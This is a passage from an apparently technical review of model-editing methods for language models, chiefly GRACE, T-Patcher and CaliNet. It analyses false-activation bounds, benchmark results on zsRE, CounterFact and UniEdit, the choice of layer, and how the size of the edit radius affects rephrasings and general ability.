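Sutton and colleagues built an editor for which they could prove how rarely an unrelated prompt fires an edit. They insert an extra block into the model, with one neuron per edit. Its key is a copy of the mistake's query, as in GRACE, so only the value needs training. Before comparing queries with keys, the block subtracts the average query from a sample of Wikipedia text and scales the result to length 1. A neuron then fires if

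x·k > 1 − θ

They set θ to 0.005, which is a radius of 0.1, or an angle of 5.7 degrees.

The proof relies on a measure of how spread out the model's queries are, which they call the intrinsic dimension, n. For queries x and y from two randomly chosen prompts, let P be the probability that (x − y)·y ≥ δ, where δ is a chosen threshold. Then

n = −1 − log₂ P, or equivalently P = 2^(−(1+n))

n is scaled so that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n = d when δ is zero. For queries of length 1, the condition is x·y ≥ 1 + δ. The theorem uses δ = 2θ(θ − 2), which puts the threshold at 0.98 when θ is 0.005. At that threshold, n measures how rarely two random prompts have queries within 11.5 degrees of each other, and each increase of 1 in n halves the chance.

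The angle of 11.5 degrees is twice the edit's own 5.7, and the proof follows from that. Suppose an edit fires on a random prompt with probability p. It then fires on both of two independent random prompts with probability p². Whenever that happens, both queries are within 5.7 degrees of the key, so they are within 11.5 degrees of each other. Random pairs are that close with probability 2^(−(1+n)), so p² can't be larger than that, and

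p ≤ 2^(−(1+n)/2)

The chance that at least one of many edits fires is at most the sum of their separate chances, so multiplying the limit for one edit by the number of edits gives a limit for the whole collection. A limit of 1 or more is useless, because no probability can exceed 1.

| n | Limit for one edit | Limit for 5,000 edits | Number of edits at which the limit is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
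| 13.9 | 0.0057 | 28.6 | 175 |
| 16.7 | 0.0022 | 10.8 | 462 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 3.5 | 1,449 |
| 40 | 0.0000007 | 0.003 | about 1.5 million |

The theorem gives a guarantee for 5,000 edits only if n is above about 23.6. The first two rows are measurements from layer 18 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Sutton and colleagues found n = 16.7 for the queries in their own block and 13.9 for GRACE's, which lack the centring step. Their printed limits for Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B on Wikipedia text imply an n of about 20 or 21.

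A value of 40 would be hard even to confirm, because it means that only one in about two trillion random pairs of prompts is close together. The 20,000 Wikipedia prompts that Sutton and colleagues sampled make only 200 million pairs.

This limit is probably very loose, because it has to hold for the worst key, one in the middle of a dense cluster of queries. If the corrected prompts are typical of those the model receives, the definition of n gives an average chance of at most 2^(−(1+n)) per edit, without the square root. At n = 20, that is about one in two million per edit, or 0.24% across 5,000 edits. A company's edits may not be typical, however, because it can't choose which mistakes its users find.

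The theorem is also useful only when the region is very small. When Sutton and colleagues raised θ to 0.05, a radius of 0.32, the limit for a single edit rose to around 10% or more in most layers. At that level, the combined limit reaches 100% after about ten edits and no longer guarantees anything. A radius of 0.5 on normalised queries corresponds to a θ of 0.125, so the theorem would guarantee very little for GRACE even if it normalised its T5 keys.

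### Tests with thousands of corrections

Sutton and colleagues tested the block with 1,000 and then 4,000 corrections at once on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba, a non-transformer model that carries information along the text without attention. The corrections came from Multi-CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements for the model to complete. False activations were extremely rare at most depths, and the models' other text hardly changed. But in Mamba's early layers, many corrections fired on each other's prompts. The theory predicts such errors where the intrinsic dimension is low, as it was in those layers.

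Sutton and colleagues then inserted 10,000 corrections into one layer of each model. All of them still worked on GPT-J and Mamba, and 99.8% worked on Llama. These rates measure only interference between corrections, because the researchers had already left out any correction for which training found no working value. No Wikipedia prompt in the test fired a correction. On the 10,877 remaining Multi-CounterFact prompts, the false activation rate was between 0.02% and 0.08%. If the rate counts each prompt that fires any correction, which seems likely given how well the corrections worked together, that is about two to nine prompts.

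At 10,000 edits, the theoretical limit on the false activation rate for the whole collection is between 5 and 22 on Wikipedia text for all three models, which is uninformative because a rate can't exceed 1. The good results are therefore evidence for the small region, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. The value of n also doesn't predict small differences well. GRACE's lower n on GPT-J makes its limit 2.6 times as high, yet Sutton and colleagues found similar false activation rates for the two methods. GRACE never had to change a radius in that comparison, because the edited prompts were mostly unrelated. Sutton and colleagues expect GRACE to do worse on related prompts.

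They didn't test rephrasings because they wanted each edit to change the answer to only one prompt. Such an edit may be little better than a lookup table for someone who asks about the pope in different words.

### Why a tight region misses rephrasings

A radius can separate rephrasings from other questions only if the rephrasings are closer to the key. Rizwan and colleagues show that they often aren't. One of their edits is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" has almost the same words but needs a different answer. Prompts like this are often closer to the edit than true rephrasings such as "Pittsburgh is a twin city of".

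One test used 500 CounterFact records, each with one rephrasing of the edited prompt and one similarly worded but irrelevant prompt. In the second layer, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edited prompt than the rephrasing was in 46% of cases on T5-small, 11% on Llama-2-7B and 10% on GPT2-XL. No radius can work in these cases, because any ball large enough to include the rephrasing also includes the irrelevant prompt. The problem is probably more common than these figures suggest, because the test used only one irrelevant prompt per record, and an edit about Pittsburgh has a similar prompt for every other city.

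GRACE starts every key with the same radius, but the right radius varies between edits, even when the rephrasing is closer to the key than the lookalike is. Suppose one edit has a rephrasing at distance 0.4 and a lookalike at 0.7, and another has them at 1.0 and 1.5. No single radius works for both edits, because any radius large enough to include the second edit's rephrasing also includes the first edit's lookalike.

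Rizwan and colleagues ran GRACE on T5-small and found that its corrections sometimes missed rephrasings and sometimes changed irrelevant answers. On CounterFact, GRACE left the answers to 86% of the irrelevant prompts unchanged but reached only 14% of the rephrasings. On zsRE, it reached 99% of the rephrasings but changed the answers to 27% of the questions unrelated to the edits.

A half-space can in principle do better than a ball, because a ball extends equally far in every direction. For example, a query might be a pair of numbers, the first reflecting its wording and the second its subject. If the edit is at (1, 3), a rephrasing at (4, 3) and a lookalike at (1, 1), the rephrasing is 3 away from the edit and the lookalike only 2, so any ball around the edit that includes the rephrasing also includes the lookalike. A patch with key (0, 1) and bias −2 gives the wording no weight. Its pre-activation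 is 1 on both the edit and the rephrasing and −1 on the lookalike, so it fires only on the first two.

But training has to find such a key. T-Patcher trains against random queries, few of which will be lookalikes, and uses no rephrasings. CaliNet uses rephrasings but no unrelated text, and GRACE uses neither. Training a trigger to distinguish Pittsburgh from Portsmouth would require both rephrasings and lookalikes, which some later designs include.

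### Which layer to edit

Researchers disagree about where to put an edit. Huang and colleagues chose the last layer for T-Patcher, and Dong and colleagues did the same for CaliNet, both after finding that later layers gave better corrections. Hartvigsen and colleagues recommend interior layers for GRACE. Sutton and colleagues got the best results about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension was highest. Rizwan and colleagues put their editor in the second layer.

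Some of the conflict comes from how the methods produce an answer. T-Patcher and CaliNet can act on every token of the answer, so both can work in the last layer. GRACE replaces only one vector, so in a model like GPT-2 it has to be in a lower layer, with an attention layer above it to carry the change to the later tokens of the answer.

"Last" and "interior" also refer to different parts of T5 in the two papers. CaliNet adds its parts to the decoder and GRACE adds its to the encoder, so a good result for the last decoder layer doesn't contradict a bad one for the last encoder layer.

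Within the encoder, there is fairly good evidence for choosing interior layers. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 sequential edits to T5 on zsRE, using half of each question's rephrasings as edits and keeping the other half for testing. They compared blocks 0, 2, 4 and 6 of the eight, numbered from 0. Blocks 2 and 4 retained the edits, preserved performance on the original questions and generalised well to the held-out rephrasings. Blocks 0 and 6 needed more keys and generalised worse, and with a small radius block 6 didn't generalise at all. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that the best layers place questions with the same meaning close together.

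Sutton and colleagues and Rizwan and colleagues make different recommendations because they measured different things. A high intrinsic dimension means that random prompts are far apart, so it is easy to exclude a question about a mountain from an edit about a submarine. It doesn't measure whether rephrasings are close. Rizwan and colleagues compared rephrasings with lookalikes at every depth. Apart from the very first layer, the early layers were where lookalikes were least likely to be closer to the edit than rephrasings were. This became more common towards the middle of the model and only slightly less common near the end. They suggest that early layers keep information about separate tokens apart and attention later blends it.

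The middle of the model is therefore a reasonable place for edits that should apply to one exact prompt, but a poor default for a distance-based method that must also recognise rephrasings. A developer using GRACE would do better to repeat Rizwan and colleagues' comparison on the model being edited, then check that a value in the chosen layer can still produce the whole answer. T-Patcher's results in the last layer don't show whether that layer would suit GRACE, because a trained key can ignore differences between queries that a plain distance counts in full.

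## The methods tested on the same models and data

The original papers can't show which of the three methods works best, because their models, data and scores have so little in common. Huang and colleagues gave T-Patcher 40,000 training examples that its edits should not affect, Dong and colleagues gave CaliNet several paraphrases of every fact, and Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GRACE only each mistake and its right answer. The GRACE and CaliNet papers both used T5, but the T5 model in the GRACE paper had about a quarter as many parameters as the smaller one in the CaliNet paper.

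In their one comparison across papers, Dong and colleagues point out that MEND's success rate falls below 70% when it makes more than 125 edits at once, while CaliNet still fills in over 70% of the blanks correctly after training on 1,000 facts. These results are hard to compare because the MEND figure comes from a different paper's tests. CaliNet also had 50,000 training steps to learn its facts, whereas MEND computes its change to the weights in one go.

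No published study seems to have tested all three methods together. Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher and CaliNet in 2023 but only described GRACE. Later comparisons tend to include T-Patcher and GRACE but not CaliNet. Examples are *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (2024), *ELDER* (2024) and the *UniEdit* benchmark (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The most recent is a December 2025 study by Chen and three others who also worked on UniEdit. *Editing Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) includes CaliNet but adapts it to a different task, correcting entries in a database of linked facts.

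### Single edits on T5-XL and GPT-J

Yao and colleagues tested the methods on T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on Natural Questions, and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Both models are much larger than those in the original papers on T-Patcher and CaliNet. The researchers made one edit at a time and undid it before the next.

The comparison also includes two other editors, KN and IKE. KN looks for the existing neurons that express a fact and changes their values. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact into the prompt, along with 32 worked examples of how to use such facts. ROME and MEMIT have no T5-XL scores because they didn't work on that model.

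Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality, in percent. Locality is again the share of outputs that stay identical. On CounterFact, it is measured on closely related subjects.

| Editor | T5-XL, zsRE | GPT-J, zsRE | T5-XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 20.71 / 19.68 / 89.01 | 54.70 / 49.20 / 37.24 | 33.57 / 23.54 / 72.72 | 99.90 / 97.53 / 1.02 |
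| SERAC | 99.80 / 99.66 / 98.13 | 90.16 / 89.96 / 99.90 | 99.89 / 98.71 / 99.93 | 99.78 / 99.41 / 98.89 |
| IKE | 67.00 / 67.11 / 63.60 | 99.96 / 99.87 / 59.21 | 97.77 / 82.99 / 37.76 | 99.61 / 72.67 / 35.57 |
| CaliNet | 5.17 / 4.81 / 72.47 | 22.72 / 0.12 / 12.03 | 7.76 / 7.57 / 27.75 | 43.58 / 0.66 / 2.69 |
| T-Patcher | 30.52 / 30.53 / 77.10 | 97.12 / 94.95 / 96.24 | 80.26 / 21.73 / 85.09 | 100.00 / 83.98 / 8.37 |
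| KE | 3.00 / 5.40 / 96.43 | 6.60 / 7.80 / 94.18 | 1.00 / 1.40 / 96.28 | 13.40 / 11.00 / 94.38 |
| MEND | 78.80 / 89.80 / 98.45 | 98.15 / 97.66 / 97.39 | 81.40 / 93.40 / 91.58 | 73.80 / 74.20 / 93.75 |
| KN | 22.51 / 22.70 / 16.43 | 11.34 / 9.40 / 90.03 | 47.86 / 46.78 / 57.10 | 1.66 / 1.38 / 58.28 |
| ROME | – | 99.18 / 94.90 / 99.19 | – | 99.80 / 86.63 / 93.61 |
| MEMIT | – | 99.23 / 87.16 / 99.62 | – | 99.90 / 73.13 / 97.17 |

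T-Patcher's results vary widely by model and dataset. On GPT-J with zsRE, it is about as good as ROME and MEND. On GPT-J with CounterFact, every edit works, but only 8.37% of the answers about related subjects stay the same. On T5-XL, it fails to correct most of the zsRE mistakes. CaliNet does badly in every test, and on GPT-J it fails to make most of its corrections and disturbs most other answers.

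Yao and colleagues attribute T-Patcher's instability to model architecture. In T5, the patch goes into the last decoder layer, and they suggest that the encoder may still hold the old fact.

This explanation doesn't fit the other evidence very well. BART also has an encoder, and T-Patcher corrected nearly all of BART's mistakes with a patch in the last decoder layer. GPT-J has no encoder, but the patch also leaves its 27 lower blocks unchanged, and the correction overrides whatever they contain. The explanation also can't account for the difference between 30.52% on zsRE and 80.26% on CounterFact, because the model and the position of the patch are the same in both.

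Unsuitable training settings seem a more likely cause. For T5-XL, Yao and colleagues used T-Patcher's default settings for BART-base, which has about a twentieth of the parameters. Fine-tuning, which normally learns almost any correction it trains on, scored only 20.71% in the same test, so the problem wasn't specific to T-Patcher. Other editors can also fail when the model changes. ROME's reliability on zsRE was 99.34% on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22.23% on OPT-13B, where a matrix it needs to invert has no inverse.

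Later in the paper, Yao and colleagues offer a better explanation for the 8.37% on GPT-J, which is that the two datasets test locality on different kinds of question. Neither the encoder nor the settings for T5-XL can explain that figure.

CounterFact's related subjects are a particularly hard test for a patch in the last layer. Before the Space Needle edit, for example, the model predicts "Seattle" as the next word for both the edited prompt and the related ones. Their queries in the last block, just before that prediction, are probably very similar, so a patch that fires on one prompt is likely to fire on the others.

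### Aliases, consequences and side effects

Yao and colleagues then ran six further tests on GPT-J. They left out CaliNet. Three of the tests use zsRE and ask whether an edit carries over to questions that it should affect:

- **Aliases** (293 questions). The edit is about the gene PRDM16, and the test question calls it "PR domain containing 16".
- **Reversed relations** (385 questions). The edit changes Nebaioth's father from Ishmael to Babur, and the test asks for Babur's son.
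- **One-step consequences** (1,037 questions). The edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The test asks which city he lived in as a student, so the answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. The researchers kept only questions for which the model already seemed to know the second fact, here the university's location.

The other three look for side effects of CounterFact edits:

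- **Other attributes** (804 questions). After an edit that turns the basketball player Grant Hill into a footballer, the model should still name the same country for him.
- **Distracting context** (804 prompts). The edited statement comes just before a related prompt, as in "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by".
- **An unrelated task.** After 100 edits in a row, the model answers PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics.

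All the scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Editor | Aliases | Reversed relations | One-step consequences | Other attributes | Distracting context | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 | 12.88 | 9.48 | 49.56 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 | 99.50 | 39.18 | 74.84 |
| T-Patcher | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 | 91.51 | 17.56 | 75.03 |
| MEND | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 | 73.50 | 32.96 | 48.86 |
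| ROME | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 | 78.94 | 50.35 | 52.12 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 | 86.78 | 60.47 | 74.62 |
| IKE | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 | 84.13 | 66.04 | 75.33 |

T-Patcher's 96.65% is the best alias score, but it may reflect a flaw. An alias question changes the subject's name and keeps the rest of the question. CounterFact's locality test also changes only the name, but the new name belongs to a different, related subject. A patch whose activation depends little on the name would score very well on aliases and very badly on related subjects, as T-Patcher did.

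The other editors follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning and IKE also scored above 70% on aliases and left at most 36% of the answers about related subjects unchanged. The four editors that scored below 45% on aliases all left more than 93% unchanged. This isn't proof, because the two tests use different datasets, but it is a good reason not to assume that the alias score measures knowledge that two names refer to the same gene.

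The score for other attributes also fits this reading. These prompts keep the subject's name but change the relation, and 91.51% of the answers stay the same after editing. But the change of format may have helped. The CounterFact edits are unfinished sentences, while these test prompts are complete questions ending in a question mark, so the query at the last token is probably quite different regardless of the relation.

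T-Patcher almost never gets the consequences of an edit right, and an example from the *UniEdit* paper suggests why. The edit changed GPT2-XL to place a certain nebula in the constellation Cepheus. The test question was which constellation borders the nebula's constellation, and the correct answer was Cygnus. With T-Patcher, the model produced "Cepheus" several times. The patch had activated, but a patch in the last layer can only make particular next words more likely, because there is no later layer to infer anything from the new fact. ROME and MEMIT edit much earlier layers, and they got about half of the consequences right.

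The 33.62% on reversed relations is harder to interpret. A patch trained to produce "Babur" has no obvious way to produce "Nebaioth". Yao and colleagues don't give the unedited model's score on these questions, so some of the right answers may not be caused by the edits.

On the distracting-context test, T-Patcher scored even lower without the distraction, at 8.37%, so the distraction can't have caused most of the damage. T-Patcher did better on PIQA, where it scored within a point of IKE. IKE doesn't change the model at all, so T-Patcher probably did little harm to the model's general abilities. Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME scored roughly 50% on PIQA after 100 edits, which is what guessing would get.

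### T-Patcher and GRACE on newer models

The December 2025 study by Chen and colleagues repeats the zsRE and CounterFact tests and adds two harder datasets. MQuAKE has questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. UniEdit has 311,000 entries from Wikidata and covers 25 fields, from chemistry to political science. Its generalisation questions mix rephrasings, aliases, reversed relations and chains of several facts, sometimes all in one question.

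The models are GPT2-XL, GPT-J, and the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The study doesn't report the number of edits per run. It follows UniEdit's procedure, in which sequential editing is a separate test, so the main results are probably for single edits.

The scoring is more lenient than Yao and colleagues'. Reliability is scored token by token, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. For generalisation, a token counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely. The same rule applies to locality, so an edit that moves the old answer from first place to fourth counts as harmless.

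The cells again give reliability, generalisation and locality, here rounded to whole percentages. MQuAKE has no locality score.

| Model | Editor | UniEdit | MQuAKE | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | none | 20 / 28 / 100 | 32 / 25 | 0 / 3 / 100 | 19 / 27 / 100 |
| GPT2-XL | T-Patcher | 91 / 59 / 88 | 98 / 35 | 99 / 34 / 88 | 94 / 97 / 98 |
| GPT2-XL | GRACE | 100 / 47 / 99 | 100 / 25 | 100 / 4 / 99 | 99 / 28 / 100 |
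| GPT-J | none | 25 / 33 / 100 | 35 / 26 | 0 / 3 / 100 | 22 / 30 / 100 |
| GPT-J | T-Patcher | 91 / 45 / 89 | 89 / 14 | 90 / 32 / 88 | 93 / 92 / 94 |
| GPT-J | GRACE | 100 / 47 / 100 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 3 / 100 | 100 / 30 / 99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 28 / 49 / 100 | 33 / 24 | 1 / 3 / 100 | 24 / 35 / 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | T-Patcher | 85 / 69 / 94 | 91 / 27 | 95 / 25 / 63 | 89 / 90 / 99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRACE | 99 / 69 / 100 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 3 / 100 | 99 / 35 / 100 |
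| Qwen3-8B | none | 33 / 46 / 100 | 36 / 25 | 1 / 2 / 100 | 28 / 38 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | T-Patcher | 88 / 49 / 93 | 86 / 25 | 89 / 27 / 80 | 89 / 87 / 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRACE | 100 / 64 / 100 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 2 / 100 | 99 / 38 / 100 |

On zsRE and CounterFact, GRACE in the form tested corrects nearly every mistake and changes almost nothing else, but the edited model scores no better than the unedited one on rephrasings. T-Patcher fails on more of its edits and causes more side effects, but it scores between 87% and 97% on zsRE's rephrasings, though it gets at most about a third of CounterFact's right. On these datasets, a developer who expects users to reword their questions would therefore gain almost nothing from this form of GRACE. T-Patcher would be much more useful for simple rewordings like zsRE's.

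T-Patcher's locality on GPT-J with CounterFact is 87.83% here, up from 8.37% in the earlier study. The lenient scoring must account for some of the rise, but it should also have raised generalisation, which instead fell from 83.98% to 31.92%, so the patches themselves must have been narrower. Chen and colleagues took their baseline settings from the paper on EasyEdit, which doesn't support T-Patcher, so it's unclear how they trained the patches. The two studies fit the trade-off between generalisation and locality that Huang and colleagues found. Fine-tuning's locality also rose, from 1.02% to 92.22%, while its generalisation fell from 97.53% to 62.94%.

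T-Patcher doesn't help with MQuAKE's combined questions on Qwen3-8B, and on GPT-J it lowers the score from 26% to 14%. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' result for one-step consequences. A patch that outputs the edited answer in the wrong place would lower the score like this.

The UniEdit column is the least trustworthy. GRACE raises generalisation by 14 to 20 points there, although it gains nothing on much simpler rephrasings. In the team's own earlier test, GRACE left GPT2-XL's score on UniEdit's generalisation questions almost unchanged, at 28.04% before editing and 28.00% after. The unedited model's reliability on UniEdit also fell from 29.69% in the earlier paper to 20.32% in the later one, so the later study must have used different questions or scored them differently. The gain could come from that change rather than from GRACE.

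That earlier test also included Llama-3.1-8B, where T-Patcher did worse than on any model in the December study. Its reliability was 73.03%, and its generalisation score of 49.83% was slightly below the unedited model's 51.81%. GRACE's reliability was 99.92%.

Token-by-token scores can also hide problems that a user would notice at once. When GPT2-XL with T-Patcher answered the question about the nebula, it correctly began with "Cepheus" but then repeated "(Cep)" until it reached the length limit. With GRACE, the model named the constellation and then wrote a normal sentence about its distance. For a drawing by Max Beckmann, the model with T-Patcher only repeated "Carl Friedrich", two of his other names. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the generated response is right, which is closer to what users care about.

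Sequential editing gives broadly similar results. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* reports that, in one test on Llama-2, T-Patcher scored 94.0% on reliability, 87.9% on generalisation and only 62.9% on locality. GRACE had the best locality in that study but generalised poorly.

### CaliNet on single edits

CaliNet's poor scores come from a test it wasn't designed for. Yao and colleagues gave it one edit at a time instead of a long list of paraphrased facts. Their overview lists CaliNet as able to make batch edits, but their batch test covers only fine-tuning, SERAC, MEND and MEMIT.

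Dong and colleagues got 100% exact match with CaliNet on ten facts and over 60% on 5,000. With only 16 slots for 100 facts, exact match was still 72.16%. A single fact should be easier to learn than a hundred, so a lack of capacity can't explain why CaliNet corrected only 22.72% of zsRE mistakes on GPT-J when tested on the same question it had just trained on.

The appendix describes only some of the settings. Yao and colleagues used a narrower copy of the feed-forward layer but don't say how narrow. For GPT-J, they put it in the last two layers instead of one. They kept the other settings at their defaults. They don't mention paraphrases.

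GPT-J also doesn't quite suit CaliNet's training method. T5 can fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence, but GPT-J only predicts the next word, so it can't use the words after a blank, as in "___ was born in Hawaii". This can't be the main problem, though, because CaliNet did even worse on T5-XL, where its reliability was 5.17% on zsRE and 7.76% on CounterFact.

The timings suggest that CaliNet hardly trained at all. Yao and colleagues measured how long each method took to make ten edits on GPT-J, using two V100 GPUs. T-Patcher needed 1,865 seconds on CounterFact and 1,825 on zsRE, or about three minutes per edit. CaliNet needed 1.88 and 1.93 seconds. (For a rough comparison, GRACE took 10 seconds for ten edits on Llama2-7B in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), on different hardware.)

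The published time for ten CaliNet edits is 1.93 seconds, which is less than 0.2 seconds per edit if each edit had its own run. Fine-tuning one layer took between 3.6 and 5.9 seconds per edit. Dong and colleagues trained CaliNet for 5,000 steps to correct 100 facts in much smaller models. Fitting 5,000 steps into 1.93 seconds would take about 2,600 steps per second, which isn't possible with a 6-billion-parameter model on those GPUs. So either CaliNet had very few training steps in this test or the published time leaves out most of the training.

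Too little training would also explain CaliNet's odd combination of low reliability and low locality. If the added layer still contained mostly random numbers, it would rarely produce the right answer. It would also change nearly every answer, because CaliNet has no threshold to keep the layer inactive. On GPT-J with zsRE, CaliNet corrected 23% of the mistakes and changed 88% of the unrelated answers.

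The near-zero generalisation on GPT-J (0.12% and 0.66%) may have a similar cause. The lack of paraphrases probably made it worse, although ROME and T-Patcher generalised well without them in the same study.

These scores are therefore poor evidence about how well CaliNet can learn corrections. They are somewhat better evidence about its side effects, because CaliNet would lack a threshold even after proper training. A fair test would train CaliNet on several hundred zsRE or CounterFact facts at once, with paraphrases and the original number of steps, and compare it with MEMIT on the same facts. Nobody seems to have published one. CaliNet would probably correct far more mistakes under those conditions, but it could easily still do badly on related subjects, because nothing in its training teaches it to keep its answers about them unchanged.

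## GRACE on larger models: rephrased questions and unrelated tasks

In the December 2025 comparison, GRACE corrected nearly every mistake on four language models, but on reworded zsRE and CounterFact prompts the edited models did no better than the unedited ones. All four models are decoder-only, meaning they have no encoder and continue a given text. Most other tests on such models show the same pattern, although the share of rephrasings that GRACE misses varies widely. Two medical studies report much worse results, probably because of how the researchers set up GRACE and the tests.

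### Two thousand edits in a row

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 2,000 sequential edits on each of three models. They counted an answer as right only if it was the model's top prediction. The table also includes GEDIT, their own method, which changes the model's weights but protects the directions in which a layer's queries vary most.

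Each cell gives the percentage of right answers on edited prompts, on rephrasings, and on other facts that the edits should leave alone.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | none | 0.1 / 0.4 / 10.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 25.0 |
| GPT2-XL | GRACE | 96.7 / 21.8 / 10.4 | 94.8 / 26.9 / 25.5 |
| GPT2-XL | GEDIT | 96.8 / 65.6 / 6.4 | 95.2 / 88.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 0.4 / 0.6 / 13.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 27.4 |
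| GPT-J | GRACE | 95.0 / 22.5 / 13.1 | 96.8 / 31.5 / 27.0 |
| GPT-J | GEDIT | 99.4 / 65.4 / 10.8 | 99.8 / 97.9 / 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 0.3 / 0.5 / 21.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GRACE | 96.2 / 10.3 / 20.5 | 93.5 / 40.5 / 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | GEDIT | 98.4 / 68.4 / 20.6 | 99.5 / 96.0 / 38.7 |

GRACE retains at least 93% of the edits in every case, and accuracy on other facts stays within a percentage point of the unedited model's. But it answers fewer than a quarter of CounterFact's rephrasings correctly, and at most about two fifths of zsRE's. GEDIT gets about two thirds right on CounterFact and around nine tenths on zsRE.

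The scores for other facts on CounterFact make GRACE look safer than it is. The unedited models answer only 11% to 21% of these prompts correctly, so GRACE could turn a right answer into a wrong one only on those. Liu and colleagues also report a looser score, the share of prompts for which the true answer is more probable than the edit's new answer. With GRACE, this fell from 78.0% to 73.9% on GPT2-XL, from 83.3% to 74.0% on GPT-J and from 89.3% to 79.3% on Llama 3. GRACE therefore disturbs some closely related facts. GEDIT, which changes the weights, scored about as well on GPT-J (77.8%) and Llama 3 (78.1%).

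### Why a rephrasing misses

GRACE takes its query from the last token of the prompt, because in a decoder-only model only that token's vector can include information from the whole question. But the vector also depends on which token is last and which word is likely to come next.

For example, Rizwan and colleagues' edited prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" ends in "is", as does the lookalike about Portsmouth, while the rephrasing "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" ends in "of". This may partly explain why lookalikes are often closer to the edit than rephrasings are. The questions in zsRE normally end in a question mark however people word them, which may help explain why GRACE catches more of their rephrasings.

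A rephrased question can also fail when it falls inside a key's radius. On Llama 3, the looser score for CounterFact's rephrasings rose from 10.4% without editing to 52.3% with GRACE. An input outside every radius goes through the model unchanged, so at least 42% of the rephrasings must have matched some key, yet only 10.3% got the wanted answer. In the other cases, the query may have matched a different edit's key, or the value may have made the new answer more probable without making it the top prediction, and a wider radius wouldn't fix either problem.

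### General-ability tests and the size of the radius

The clearest test of the radius is in *Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024). The paper made 100 sequential zsRE edits on Llama-2-7B, then ran eight benchmarks covering exam questions, mathematics, programming, common sense, logical inference, and reading in Chinese and other languages. GRACE edited layer 30 of 32, with a radius of 1.

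With GRACE, all eight scores matched the unedited model's to the first decimal place, averaging 32.7. After the same number of edits, the average was 18.3 with ROME and about 3 with MEMIT and MEND. Most likely, no benchmark question came within the radius of any key. Preserving these scores is an advantage over changing the weights, but the test is easy because many benchmark prompts are long and start with several worked examples, unlike a short zsRE question.

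*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* also covers GRACE, and its models include Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL. It warns that most editors preserve a model's abilities for only a few dozen edits, but this is weak evidence about GRACE because five of the seven methods it covers change the weights. In its most extreme test, models with 10,000 edits from ROME, MEMIT or a similar method, PMET, answered every input with an empty string or random characters. GRACE shouldn't fail like that as long as most inputs stay outside its radii.

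Lin and colleagues found that GRACE's edits had a reliability of 99.8% and a generalisation score of 30.2%, using one rephrasing per edit. Even 30.2% may overstate how well the edits generalised. All-or-nothing scoring of 100 edits would give whole percentages, so the scores probably include partial credit for answers with some of the right tokens. Under that kind of scoring, the unedited models in the December 2025 comparison got 27% to 38% on zsRE's rephrasings. Lin and colleagues also got exactly 30.2% when they moved GRACE to layer 20. The scores would be identical if no rephrasing matched a key in either layer, because both would then be the unedited model's.

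They then increased the radius in layer 20. Reliability stayed at 98% or 99% throughout.

| Radius | Rephrasings | MMLU (exam questions) | CommonsenseQA | TyDiQA (13 languages) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edits | not reported | 46.8 | 49.6 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 30.2 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 23.0 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
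| 20 | 97.3 | 46.2 | 12.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

This strongly supports the explanation based on distance. With a radius of 20, the model gives the wanted answer to nearly every rephrasing, so the stored values work well on other wordings once they apply. But at that radius the model can no longer write a working program or answer questions in other languages, and it does worse than guessing on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. With a radius of 10, it loses ten points on CommonsenseQA and still gets only about half of the rephrasings right. A radius between 10 and 20 might be better, but Lin and colleagues didn't try one. They also couldn't explain why MMLU hardly changed.

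The choice of layer matters too. With the radius fixed at 10, placing GRACE in layer 30 did the least damage, with scores of 46.4 on CommonsenseQA and 17.4 on MBPP. In layer 10, CommonsenseQA fell to 8.7, MBPP to zero, and MMLU to 23.1, about what guessing among four options would get. According to Lin and colleagues, activations in a shallow layer differ less between inputs because the model has done less computation by that point, so the same radius covers far more unrelated inputs.

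They conclude that deeper layers are a better choice for GRACE. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer can't carry a radius over from one layer to another. A fair comparison would set each layer's radius relative to the typical distance between queries in that layer, and report how many rephrasings GRACE catches at each layer. Rizwan and colleagues compared distances within each layer, and their results favoured early layers instead.

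### Medical models that combine images and text

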